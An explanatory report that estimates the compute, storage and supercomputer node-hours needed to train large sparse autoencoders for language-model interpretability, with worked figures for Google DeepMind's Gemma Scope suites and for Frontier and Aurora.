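# Compute budgets of large sparse autoencoder runs and the capacity of exascale supercomputers

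## What is a sparse autoencoder run, and what is an exascale supercomputer?

A sparse autoencoder is a two-layer neural network trained to break the internal activity of a language model into separate, more readable parts. It is a tool of interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained networks. The design is simple, but the largest examples have tens of millions of units and learn from billions of data points. Google DeepMind used more than 20% as much computing for a single suite of sparse autoencoders as OpenAI used to train its 2020 language model, GPT-3, according to *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). The US Department of Energy is one of the few institutions outside the AI companies that own hardware on that scale. Its three exascale supercomputers, Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, can each perform more than a billion billion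 arithmetic operations per second.

### Why researchers train sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of d numbers called the activation vector. The individual numbers seldom have a clear meaning to a person.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) studies Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, and starts from two hypotheses about activation vectors. The first is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. The second is that a model represents more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to each other. If both are right, each token's vector is roughly a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and a sparse autoencoder is a way to find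 that set.

One unit of their largest autoencoder responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Other units respond to deception, power-seeking or security holes in code, and when the researchers manually raised or lowered the activations of such units, the model's output changed to match. This is why the method interests people who work on AI safety. Templeton and colleagues caution that a unit for lying shows that the model has a representation of lying, but doesn't show that the model lies.

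### The encoder and the decoder

The first layer, the encoder, turns an activation vector x into n values, one for each latent (a unit of the wide layer). The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from them:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc is a matrix with n rows and d columns, W_dec has d rows and n columns, and the two b terms are learned offsets. The function σ sets most of the n values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent. Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss as small as possible, and in Gemma Scope the loss was

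‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents),

where λ sets the price of using one more latent. Lieberum and colleagues let a latent stay active only if its value exceeded a threshold, which the autoencoder learned separately for each latent. Templeton and colleagues zeroed only the negative values, and penalised the total size of the activations instead of their number.

In a toy example with d = 2 and n = 4, the offsets are zero and the four latents, A to D, have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0), which serve as both the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec. For the activation vector x = (3.1, 3.9), the encoder computes 3.1, 3.9, 4.98 and −3.1. Every latent has a threshold of 4.5, which only C exceeds, so f = (0, 0, 4.98, 0). The decoder returns 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (2.99, 3.98), and the squared error is 0.02.

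If λ is 0.1, using latent C alone gives a loss of 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12. Latents A and B together would rebuild x perfectly, but the penalty for two active latents is 0.2, so C alone has the lower loss. If λ is 0.01, the loss is 0.03 for C alone and 0.02 for A and B, so A and B are better. The kind of description the autoencoder learns therefore depends on λ, and no formula gives the right value in advance.

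The autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any token, or about one in 110,000 for the largest autoencoder (derived). Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not activate over a sample of ten million tokens. By that test, 65% of the largest autoencoder's latents were dead.

### The stages of a run

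Researchers begin a run by choosing a subject model, the language model they will study, and a site, the place in that model where they record activations. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. They chose it partly because its vectors have fewer dimensions than those inside the layers, so training takes less compute. Gemma Scope covered three sites in every layer of two models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model.

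The next step is activation extraction, in which the researchers run text through the subject model and record the activation vector at the site for each token, leaving out markers such as those for the start and end of a text. Gemma Scope used between 4 and 16 billion tokens per autoencoder. Neighbouring tokens come from the same passage and tend to give similar vectors, so Lieberum and colleagues shuffled the vectors in buckets of about a million. They suspected that a more thorough shuffle would add little, but did not test this.

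They then wrote everything to disk. At 32 bits per number, 8 billion vectors from one site of the 9-billion-parameter model filled about 100 TiB, or 110 terabytes, and the whole project stored about 20 PiB. They calculated that keeping the vectors for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as running the subject model over the text again. Generating vectors on the fly and discarding them after use makes sense where disk space is short, disks are slow, or the researchers already know exactly which autoencoders they want.

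At each training step, the autoencoder reconstructs a batch of vectors, 4,096 of them in Gemma Scope, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Training on eight billion vectors takes about two million steps (derived). For an autoencoder with 131,072 latents, a step took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so a full run at that pace lasts about a day (derived). Because the steps are so short, data must be read from disk quickly. One autoencoder on the 9-billion-parameter model needed more than 1 GiB of new vectors per second. Lieberum and colleagues had several training jobs share the same data servers, so that one read from disk could supply all of them.

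Gemma Scope repeated most runs with different sparsity settings, so sharing the extracted activations saved compute. Researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality, so they usually train several with different values of λ and let users pick. Gemma Scope has more than 400 autoencoders ignoring the sparsity settings and more than 2,000 counting them, or about five for each combination of model, site and width (derived). Each group of five needs five training runs but only one extraction.

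A sparse autoencoder run consists of two computing jobs. The first, extraction, runs a large, deep model forward over text, and the second, training, passes stored vectors through a very wide, very shallow network. The compute needed for training grows with the number of latents times the number of tokens.

### What an exascale machine consists of

The unit of work for both jobs is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with a decimal point. The toy encoder above needs 16 FLOP, made up of eight multiplications and eight additions, including those for the offsets. A run's compute is its total number of FLOP, while a machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second. One teraFLOP (TFLOP) is 10¹² operations, and an exascale machine performs at least 10¹⁸ per second in 64-bit arithmetic.

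Exascale speed is usually judged by the TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve one very large system of linear equations. El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora ranked second, third and fourth on TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) list, behind China's LineShine. The top ten did not change in November, according to the Chinese news report *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), and only five machines reach exascale speed on the test. El Capitan is mainly used for classified nuclear weapons work and sits in the secure zone of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, according to LLNL's *El Capitan* page, so this report uses Frontier and Aurora as its examples. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory, opened to general users in early 2025.

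A supercomputer of this kind is about ten thousand separate computers, called nodes, connected by a very fast network. The *Frontier User Guide* from OLCF, the Oak Ridge facility that runs the machine, describes a node with one ordinary processor and four AMD MI250X cards. Each card has two GPUs, the chips that do nearly all the arithmetic. Each GPU has 64 GB of high-bandwidth memory, which can deliver 1.6 TB/s, or 12.8 TB/s across the node's eight GPUs (derived). Data from elsewhere arrive much more slowly. A GPU receives data from the ordinary processor's memory at 36 GB/s at most, and the network carries 100 GB/s in and out of the whole node. Programs therefore run well when they fetch data once and do a lot of arithmetic on them.

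Activations saved for training would be stored on the supercomputer's file system. Frontier's file system, Orion, has 679 PB of usable space, and Gemma Scope's 20 PiB of activations would fill about 3% of it (derived). But a project's shared work area has a quota of 50 TB, less than half of what one site of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model needed, and OLCF deletes files after 90 days. A team would have to negotiate more space or generate activations as training needs them. Allen, Anchell and colleagues (2025) describe Aurora's flash storage system in *Aurora*. It has about 220 PB of space after data protection and a theoretical peak bandwidth of 31 TB/s.

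### Number formats and peak speeds

A GPU's speed depends on how many bits each number takes. Scientific simulations mostly use FP64, a 64-bit format that keeps about 16 significant digits. FP32 keeps about seven. BF16 covers the same range of magnitudes as FP32 in half the space, but keeps only two or three significant digits. Neural networks work well at this lower precision, as Intel explains in its overview of the GPU family used in Aurora, and most now train in BF16 or smaller formats. Gemma Scope is an exception, since Lieberum and colleagues used 32-bit precision in all their experiments.

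The table gives figures per card, with speeds in TFLOP per second. Where it shows two AMD values, the lower is for general vector arithmetic and the higher is for the matrix units, which do only matrix multiplication. The higher value applies here because an autoencoder's computation is mostly matrix multiplication.

| | Frontier | Aurora | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 9,856 | 10,624 | 11,520 |
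| GPU card | AMD MI250X | Intel Max 1550 | AMD MI300A |
| Cards per node | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Memory per card | 128 GB | 128 GB | 128 GB, shared with the CPU |
| Memory bandwidth per card | 3.2 TB/s | 3.3 TB/s | 5.3 TB/s |
| FP64 | 47.9 / 95.7 | 45.9 derived, 29.2 measured | 61.3 / 122.6 |
| FP32 | 47.9 / 95.7 | 45.9 derived, 44.0 measured | 122.6 |
| BF16 | 383 | 734 derived, 420 measured | 980.6 |
| BF16 per node (derived) | 1,532 | 2,520 from the measured rate | 3,922 |

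The AMD speeds are the vendor's published peaks for the MI250X and the MI300A. Aurora's are calculated, because its GPUs are a slower version of the standard part. Intel lists 256 operations per clock tick for each core in FP64 or FP32, and 4,096 in BF16. *Aurora Machine Overview*, from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), lists 448 of every 512 arithmetic engines as active, which leaves 112 cores per card. At the top clock speed of 1.6 GHz, each card therefore peaks at 45.9 TFLOP/s in FP64 and FP32, and 734 TFLOP/s in BF16.

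Those figures are upper limits. When Allen and colleagues timed matrix multiplication across the machine, FP32 came within 4% of its limit, but FP64 reached only 64% and BF16 57%, most likely because the GPUs lower their clock speed to stay within a power limit. The Next Platform, a trade publication, got an FP64 rating of 31.5 TFLOP/s for this version from Intel, which is close to the measured value. The measured rates are the safer basis for estimates.

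El Capitan's BF16 entry is also uncertain. LLNL's listed half-precision peak for the whole system works out to 396 TFLOP/s per card (derived), well under half of AMD's figure.

### Utilisation and node-hours

No real program runs at peak speed. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a program achieves, and Lieberum and colleagues put it at 50.8% for the 45-millisecond steps above. The figure means little without the peak it refers to. Half of Frontier's published BF16 peak is not comparable to half of Aurora's measured one, because the measured rate already includes some of the losses.

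The Department of Energy's facilities allocate computing time in node-hours. A node-hour is the use of one node, with all its GPUs, for one hour, and it counts in full even if the job leaves most of the GPUs idle. The node-hours a run needs can be estimated by dividing its total FLOP by the product of the node's peak FLOP per second, the utilisation and 3,600 seconds. One Frontier node-hour provides 5.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at full BF16 peak and half that at 50% utilisation (both derived).

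AI developers more often count GPU-hours, but that unit is ambiguous on Frontier. Each node has four MI250X cards, but each card holds two chips, and the system's software treats each chip as a separate GPU with 64 GB of memory. One node-hour is therefore four GPU-hours if you count cards, or eight if you count chips as the job scheduler does, so "8,000 GPU-hours on Frontier" could mean 2,000 node-hours or 1,000. Each Aurora node has six cards, which also hold two halves each, so one node-hour there is six or twelve GPU-hours. Node-hours avoid this ambiguity, and the full Frontier system supplies 236,544 of them a day, while the full Aurora system supplies 254,976 (both derived).

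## How is the compute of a sparse autoencoder run calculated?

A run's total FLOP is the number of tokens multiplied by the FLOP per token. Training takes about 12nd FLOP per token, where n is the number of latents and d is the length of the activation vector. Extracting the activations from the subject model takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters the model uses per token. Both formulas come from counting the operations in matrix multiplications, which account for nearly all the arithmetic.

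### Training costs about 12nd FLOP per token

The encoder multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix of n × d weights. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so this takes 2 × n × d FLOP. For the toy autoencoder, with n = 4 and d = 2, that gives the 16 FLOP counted earlier. The decoder has as many weights as the encoder, so the full forward pass requires 4 × n × d FLOP.

Training then needs gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if a given number rose slightly. Computing them is called the backward pass, and it takes up to four more products of the same size:

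- The reconstruction error times the latent values gives the gradients of the decoder's weights.
- The reconstruction error times the decoder's weights gives the gradients of the latents.
- The latents' gradients times x give the gradients of the encoder's weights.
- The latents' gradients times the encoder's weights give the gradient of the pre-bias, an offset that many autoencoders subtract from x before encoding it.

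*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) lists the same six computations and counts six FLOP per parameter, or 12*nd* FLOP for an autoencoder with 2*nd* weights. Six FLOP per parameter is also the usual rule for training language models. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026), for example, uses it to calculate how many tokens a model can be trained on with a given compute budget.

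The rule is more accurate for deep networks than for autoencoders. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing for AI, explains that the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass in every layer except the first, where it takes the same amount because no earlier layer needs a gradient. This exception makes little difference in a network of a hundred layers, but an autoencoder has only two, so it lowers the total to 10nd. The pre-bias raises the total back to 12nd, but only if the software computes the gradient with respect to the encoder's input separately for every token.

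Published counts therefore differ. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) gives total FLOP for autoencoders on three small language models, and a training count of 10nd reproduces all the totals (derived). The itemised list in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) adds up to about 13nd (derived). An estimate based on 12nd could therefore be about 20% too high or 8% too low, a small error compared with the uncertainty about utilisation.

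The optimiser adds negligible compute. Epoch AI counts about 18 FLOP per parameter for each update with Adam, the optimiser most of these projects use. Gemma Scope made one update for every 4,096 tokens, so the updates added less than 0.1% to the compute per token (derived).

### Checking the formula against a published timing

A Gemma Scope training step can be used as a test. It took 45 milliseconds on eight chips, with 131,072 latents and 4,096 vectors. Lieberum and colleagues reported 50.8% utilisation but did not name the subject model or the chip's peak speed. The calculation below assumes Gemma 2 9B, for which d = 3,584, and Google's BF16 peak of 123 TFLOP/s per TPUv3 chip.

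12 × 131,072 × 3,584 × 4,096 ≈ 2.31 × 10¹³ FLOP per step

2.31 × 10¹³ FLOP ÷ 0.045 s ≈ 513 TFLOP/s

513 ÷ (8 × 123) ≈ 52%

The result is close to the reported figure, although rounding of the 45-millisecond figure accounts for less than half of the gap. Other assumptions fit much worse. Using 10nd for the compute would give 43%, and using the vector lengths of the 2- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models would give 34% and 67% (all derived).

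The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Google DeepMind calculated the 50.8% by dividing a FLOP count by a time and a peak speed. The match mostly shows that both calculations count FLOPs in the same way, and it doesn't show how many operations the chips carried out. 12nd is still useful for planning, because together with a utilisation of about one half it predicts the measured time.

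The match also suggests that the chips probably rounded numbers to BF16 for the multiplications, which is the default on TPUs. Lieberum and colleagues used 32-bit precision throughout, but 123 TFLOP/s is a 16-bit speed, and TPUs are much slower at true 32-bit multiplication.

### How OpenAI's sparse kernels save up to five sixths of the compute

Most of the 12nd FLOP go into multiplying by zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI avoided this when it trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. OpenAI's autoencoders use an activation function called TopK, which keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. Its researchers wrote GPU programs called kernels to skip the zeros. In the table, B is the number of tokens in a batch, and the compute figures follow from the paper's description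 of each operation (derived).

| Operation | Dense FLOP per token | FLOP per token with sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward pass | 2nd | 2nd |
| Decoder forward pass | 2nd | 2kd |
| Decoder weight gradient | 2nd | 2kd |
| Latent gradient | 2nd | 2kd |
| Encoder weight gradient | 2nd | 2kd |
| Pre-bias gradient | 2nd | 2nd/B |
| Total | 12nd | 2nd + 8kd + 2nd/B |

The decoder's forward pass adds up one column of weights for each active latent, so it needs only k of the n columns. The decoder's weight gradient is zero in the other columns. TopK also blocks the gradient to every latent it sets to zero, which leaves k latent gradients to compute and k rows of the encoder's weights to update.

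The pre-bias is the same for every token, so Gao and colleagues compute its gradient by summing the latents' gradients over the batch and then multiplying by the encoder's weights once, instead of once per token.

The encoder's forward pass cannot be shortened this way, because the GPU has to compute all n values to find the k largest. That leaves about 2 × n × d FLOPs, a sixth of the dense total, which is why Gao and colleagues put the theoretical saving at "up to 6x". In theory, even moderately wide autoencoders come close to this limit. With n = 131,072 and k = 128, the four sparse products together add 0.4% to the compute of the encoder's forward pass (derived).

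The pre-bias trick, which accounts for one of the six parts, works just as well in a dense program. Sparse kernels use one-fifth of the compute of a careful dense implementation, which needs 10nd. Gao and colleagues also use about 10% more compute for an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to predict the error left by the live ones, so a realistic figure for sparse kernels is closer to 2.2nd (derived).

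Actual speed-ups can be much smaller than FLOP counts suggest. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed sparse kernels on 128 GPUs while training a cross-layer transcoder. This relative of the autoencoder uses latents from one layer to predict the outputs of blocks in that layer and all later ones. Its decoder has about 18 times as many weights as its encoder (derived), so skipping zeros in the decoder should cut FLOPs by far more than a factor of six. The training step became only 2.9 times faster, falling from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds. Much of that gain came from dividing the weights among the GPUs differently, which cut the step to 0.552 seconds even with dense multiplication. The best sparse kernel then made the step about 1.6 times faster (derived). Its speed-up was smaller than the FLOP count suggests partly because sparse operations spend much of their time fetching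 data from memory.

The kernels are easier to use with a fixed k, because the amount of computation per token is known in advance. With thresholds like Gemma Scope's, the number of active latents varies from token to token. Google DeepMind nonetheless used a variant of OpenAI's kernels for the multi-layer models in its second suite, according to *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). The kernels made compute grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of with its square.

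Getting below 2nd FLOP per vector requires a different kind of autoencoder. Mudide and colleagues split theirs into many small ones, called experts, with a router that sends each vector to just one of them. With 128 experts, each vector needs about 128 times fewer FLOP than in an ordinary autoencoder of the same total width. However, several experts may need to learn the same latent, and at equal width the split autoencoders reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK ones. At equal compute, they were more accurate. These experiments mainly used GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and the trade-off may differ at the scale of GPT-4.

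### Extraction costs about 2N FLOP per token

Extracting activations requires only a forward pass. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts a forward pass at about two FLOP per parameter for many types of layer because, as in the encoder, each weight requires one multiplication and one addition. Extraction therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters.

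N counts only the parameters that a token uses. Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight of its 128 experts in each layer, and *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) counts only those eight. In *MoE-CAP* (2024), utilisation figures based on active experts were within 0.05% of those from a profiler, a program that records what the chip does.

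The 2N rule leaves out part of the compute for attention, the mechanism by which a model compares each token with earlier ones. This part grows with the length of the text. The totals that Ghilardi and colleagues published imply an extra term of 4 × layers × context length × d (derived). With texts of 1,024 tokens, this term added 22% to the extraction compute for their smallest subject model and 8% for their largest. Gao and colleagues used texts of only 64 tokens, which makes the term sixteen times smaller.

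Researchers can also stop the forward pass at the layer they record. Recording halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, as Anthropic did, would then take about N FLOP per token instead of 2N, and recording five sixths of the way through GPT-4, as OpenAI did, would take about 1.7N (both derived). Researchers who train a suite of autoencoders covering every layer have to run nearly the whole model, but they can still skip the final step, which turns the last activation vector into a prediction of the next token. In Gemma 2 9B, the weights for that step make up about a tenth of all parameters.

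Total compute also depends on how many of the extracted vectors are kept and whether they are reused. Zhuo and colleagues keep at most 512 tokens from each text and discard the rest, so that every batch mixes many different texts. If a text had 4,096 tokens (an assumption), extraction would take eight times as much compute per kept vector as it would if every vector were kept. Reusing stored vectors reduces the compute needed for extraction. In some of their GPT-2 runs, Gao and colleagues went through 6.4 billion tokens eight times, and a team that stored the vectors would need to extract them only once.

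### The width at which training costs as much as extraction

The two costs are equal when 12nd = 2N, which gives

n = N / (6d).

With ideal sparse kernels, training compute is 2·n·d and the break-even width rises to N/d. Training an autoencoder narrower than this takes less compute than extracting its data, if it uses each vector once and no other autoencoder uses the same data.

Gemma 2 9B has about 9.24 billion parameters and d = 3,584, so the break-even width is about 430,000 latents for dense training and 2.6 million for ideal sparse kernels. For a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion active parameters and d = 7,168, the break-even widths are about 740,000 and 4.5 million latents (all derived). The second model uses more than three times as many parameters per token, but its activation vectors are twice as long, so the break-even width less than doubles. Recording activations halfway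 through either model would halve these widths.

Most projects train more than one autoencoder on the same text. Ghilardi and colleagues write the total compute as A + LT, where A is the compute for extraction, T the compute for training one autoencoder and L the number of autoencoders. A is counted only once because a single forward pass produces the vectors for every layer. The next table applies this formula to autoencoders with 131,072 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, where extraction takes 18.5 billion FLOP per token (all figures derived).

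| Autoencoders sharing one forward pass | Dense training cost ÷ extraction cost | Sparse-kernel training cost ÷ extraction cost | Break-even width, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 430,000 |
| 5 (one layer, five sparsity settings) | 1.5 | 0.25 | 86,000 |
| 210 (42 layers, five settings each) | 64 | 11 | 2,000 |

Running the language model takes most of the compute when a team trains a single autoencoder of this width, but training a whole suite of autoencoders takes nearly all of it, which makes sparse kernels much more important. This also depends on storage, because the autoencoders can share a forward pass only if the vectors are saved to disk or all the autoencoders train at the same time.

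Training fewer autoencoders is therefore the most direct way to reduce the compute of a suite. Ghilardi and colleagues grouped neighbouring layers with similar activations and trained one autoencoder for each group. For Pythia 1B, an open model with 16 layers, training six autoencoders instead of 16 cut the total compute from 12.5 × 10¹⁸ to 5.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Extraction was only 14% of the original total (derived), so nearly all of the reduction came from training. The share of activation variance that the autoencoders did not explain rose by about 1.5 percentage points.

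### What the formulas leave out

Both formulas cover a single successful run, but a project includes many other runs. Before comparing TopK with an older design on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues tuned the older design over four learning rates, five sparsity penalties and two schedules for reviving dead latents. Trying every combination would take 40 runs of 51 billion tokens each (derived). This would have required too much compute for their largest autoencoders, so they tuned the learning rate on small ones and extrapolated.

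Sparsity penalties are a common reason for repeated runs. Zhuo and colleagues aimed for 360 active latents per token with one such penalty, but got 452 even after a search that took several runs. Some runs also fail outright. Gao and colleagues found that autoencoder training on GPT-4 could diverge at high learning rates unless they capped the size of the gradients.

Evaluation runs the subject model again with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the original activation vector, to measure how much worse the model's predictions become. Lieberum and colleagues used 2,048 texts of 1,024 tokens each, or about 2.1 million tokens. That is far fewer than the 8 billion tokens in a typical Gemma Scope run, but repeating the evaluation for 2,000 autoencoders would take about 4 billion tokens, as many as the suite's smallest extractions (derived).

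Automated labelling, in which a language model explains what each latent responds to, can take far more compute. Ghilardi and colleagues showed a Gemini model 20 short passages per latent, 640 tokens in total, and asked it for an explanation. They then scored the explanation by having the model use it to predict where the latent would activate. Because of the expense, they did this for only 64 latents per autoencoder. At the same rate, explaining all 16 million latents of OpenAI's largest autoencoder would send about 10 billion tokens through the labelling model, not counting scoring (derived). OpenAI trained that autoencoder on 40 billion tokens, so if the labelling model were as large as GPT-4, the explanations would take roughly a quarter of the compute needed to run GPT-4 over the training text.

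## What did Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope suites cost?

Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in July 2024, took a little over 6 × 10²² FLOP to train. Google DeepMind has not published a total for Gemma Scope 2, the larger suite from December 2025. An estimate based on the list of what it released is about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming that its autoencoders trained on as many tokens as similar ones in the earlier suite.

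### The published percentages in FLOP

Lieberum and colleagues put Gemma Scope's compute at over 20% of GPT-3's. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (OpenAI, 2020) gives GPT-3's training compute as 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which is six FLOP per parameter per token for 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. 20% of that is about 6.3 × 10²² FLOP (derived).

In their blog post announcing the suite, Lieberum and colleagues used another yardstick, about 15% of the compute that went into training Gemma 2 9B. The Gemma Team's report on that model family, *Gemma 2* (2024), gives 9.24 billion parameters and 8 trillion training tokens for the 9B model. The same rule of six FLOP per parameter per token then gives

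6 × 9.24 × 10⁹ × 8 × 10¹² ≈ 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP,

and 15% of that is 6.7 × 10²² FLOP (derived). The blog post leaves out one part of Gemma 2 9B's cost. The model learned partly by imitating the predictions of a larger model, and the 15% doesn't count the compute for producing those predictions.

Any total between about 6.4 and 6.9 × 10²² FLOP fits both statements, allowing for some rounding in "about 15%". This agreement checks only the conversion, since both percentages presumably come from the same internal count.

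Training Gemma 2 27B on 13 trillion tokens took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Gemma Scope used about 3% of that (both derived). The comparison with GPT-3, which was four years old in 2024, makes the suite's compute sound larger than it was for a company like Google. At the speed of the 45-millisecond training step described earlier, training the whole suite would take a thousand TPUv3 chips 12 days (derived).

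### Rebuilding the total from the list of autoencoders

Lieberum and colleagues published the layer, site, width and token count of every autoencoder they trained, which is enough to estimate each one's training compute with the dense formula, 12nd FLOP per token. They trained the narrowest autoencoders, with 16,384 latents, on 4 billion tokens, the widest, with 1,048,576 latents, on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion.

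The three sites in each layer don't all have the same vector length. The residual stream and the output of the MLP block, which processes each token separately, have vectors of 2,304 numbers in the 2B model, 3,584 in the 9B model and 4,608 in the 27B model. At the attention site, the researchers joined the outputs of all the attention heads into one vector. *Gemma 2* lists 8 heads of size 256 for the 2B model and 16 for the 9B model, so the joined vectors have 2,048 and 4,096 numbers.

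The largest item in the suite is the set of autoencoders with 131,072 latents at all three sites in all 42 layers of the 9B model. One sparsity setting costs

12 × 131,072 × (4,096 + 3,584 + 3,584) × 42 × 8 × 10⁹ ≈ 6.0 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The table repeats this calculation for the rest of the suite, with five sparsity settings assumed throughout. The autoencoder counts are from before multiplying by five. All values in the last two columns are reconstructions.

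| Part of Gemma Scope | Autoencoders | Compute, 10²¹ FLOP | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, every layer and site, 16,384 and 131,072 latents | 252 | 31.6 | 53% |
| 2B and 9B, three layers each, 1,048,576 latents | 6 | 17.8 | 30% |
| 2B, every layer and site, 16,384 and 65,536 latents | 156 | 6.1 | 10% |
| 2B and 9B, one layer each, a series of other widths | 8 | 2.6 | 4% |
| 27B, three layers, 131,072 latents | 3 | 0.9 | 1% |
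| 9B chat version, three layers, 16,384 and 131,072 latents | 6 | 0.7 | 1% |
| 2B, transcoders in every layer | 26 | 0.2 | under 1% |
| All training | 457 | 59.9 | 100% |
| Extraction | | 1.0 | |

A transcoder has the same two layers as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of rebuilding its input. Training it takes the same amount of compute as training a sparse autoencoder of the same width.

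The reconstructed total, including extraction, is 6.1 × 10²² FLOP, which is 3% below a fifth of GPT-3's compute and 9% below the blog post's figure. The weakest input is the number of sparsity settings. The table has 431 autoencoders, excluding transcoders, so if the release contained exactly 2,000, the average would be 4.6 settings each and the training total would be 5.5 × 10²² FLOP. Counting 10nd instead of 12nd FLOP per token would lower the five-setting total to 5.0 × 10²² (all derived).

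The small gap leaves little compute for trial runs. Lieberum and colleagues tuned at least one training parameter by sweeping it across several layers and sites, so either the published percentages exclude those sweeps or the sweeps used little compute compared with the final runs.

### A few wide autoencoders took almost a third of the compute

The six autoencoders with 1,048,576 latents account for 30% of the training compute. Each has eight times as many latents as a 131,072-latent autoencoder at the same site and trained on twice as many tokens, so it took 16 times as much compute. The largest run in the suite by compute, one of these six on the 9B model, took about 7.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP (derived).

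That run would have lasted about 17 days on eight TPUv3 chips (derived). Lieberum and colleagues used eight-chip groups for most of the suite, but trained some autoencoders, especially the widest, on 4 or 16 of the newer TPUv5p chips. Gemma Scope therefore used a fifth of the compute of GPT-3 without any large training job. Its more than 2,000 small jobs could run in any order once the activations were on disk.

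Extraction took little compute because all sites and sparsity settings shared the same pass of the subject model over the text. The estimate in the table assumes 16 billion tokens through the 2B and 9B models and 8 billion through the other two, at 2N FLOP per token. That comes to 1.6% of the training compute. If each autoencoder had needed its own pass, extraction would have taken about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, three times as much as training (derived).

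The 27B model is an exception because Google DeepMind trained autoencoders on only three of its 46 layers. Few runs shared each pass through a large model, so extraction took half as much compute as training (derived). A project that studies a few sites in a very large model will divide its compute more like this than like the rest of the suite.

### Gemma Scope 2: more than its trillion parameters suggest

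Gemma Scope 2 covers Gemma 3, Google's next family of open models, in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes autoencoders at three sites in every layer of every model, along with transcoders for every layer. Each comes in two widths, 16,384 and 262,144 latents, and two levels of sparsity. Four layers in each model have more options, including residual-stream autoencoders with 1,048,576 latents.

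The published figures on resource use are about 110 petabytes of stored data and over 1 trillion trained parameters, both from the *Gemma Scope 2* blog post. There is no published FLOP total, and the technical paper does not give the number of training tokens.

Multiplying the trillion parameters by six FLOP and an assumed 8 billion tokens gives a rough estimate of 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. The estimate would be 2.4 × 10²² with 4 billion tokens and 9.6 × 10²² with 16 billion (all derived). By these figures, Gemma Scope 2 would have used about as much compute as the first suite, which is hard to believe because Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model.

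The parameter count is probably the problem. The published list for the first suite gives 222 billion parameters if each combination of width and site counts once, and 1.1 trillion if all five sparsity settings count. Google DeepMind's description of "hundreds of billions" fits the smaller number. The quick estimate would give only about a sixth of Gemma Scope's real compute if applied to 222 billion parameters. The "over 1 trillion" figure for Gemma Scope 2 also leaves out the variants if Google DeepMind counted the same way again. The list for that suite gives about 1.6 trillion parameters without the variants, and 4.5 trillion with all sparsity settings and both versions of each transcoder (all derived).

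Rebuilding the total from the list avoids this problem. The calculation takes layer counts and vector lengths from the Gemma 3 models' public configurations, which range from 18 layers and vectors of 640 numbers in the smallest model to 62 layers and vectors of 5,376 numbers in the largest. It treats the vectors at all sites in a model as equally long, which changes the result by only 2 or 3%. It also assumes the same token counts as in the first suite: 4 billion for 16,384 latents, 16 billion for 1,048,576 and 8 billion for the rest.

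- The suites covering every layer contain 3,760 autoencoders and transcoders and take 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP.
- The wider choice at four layers per model adds 960 more and 0.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

The total is 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP, three to four times as much as Gemma Scope. The 27B model accounts for about half of it (all figures derived). Extraction would add about half a percent.

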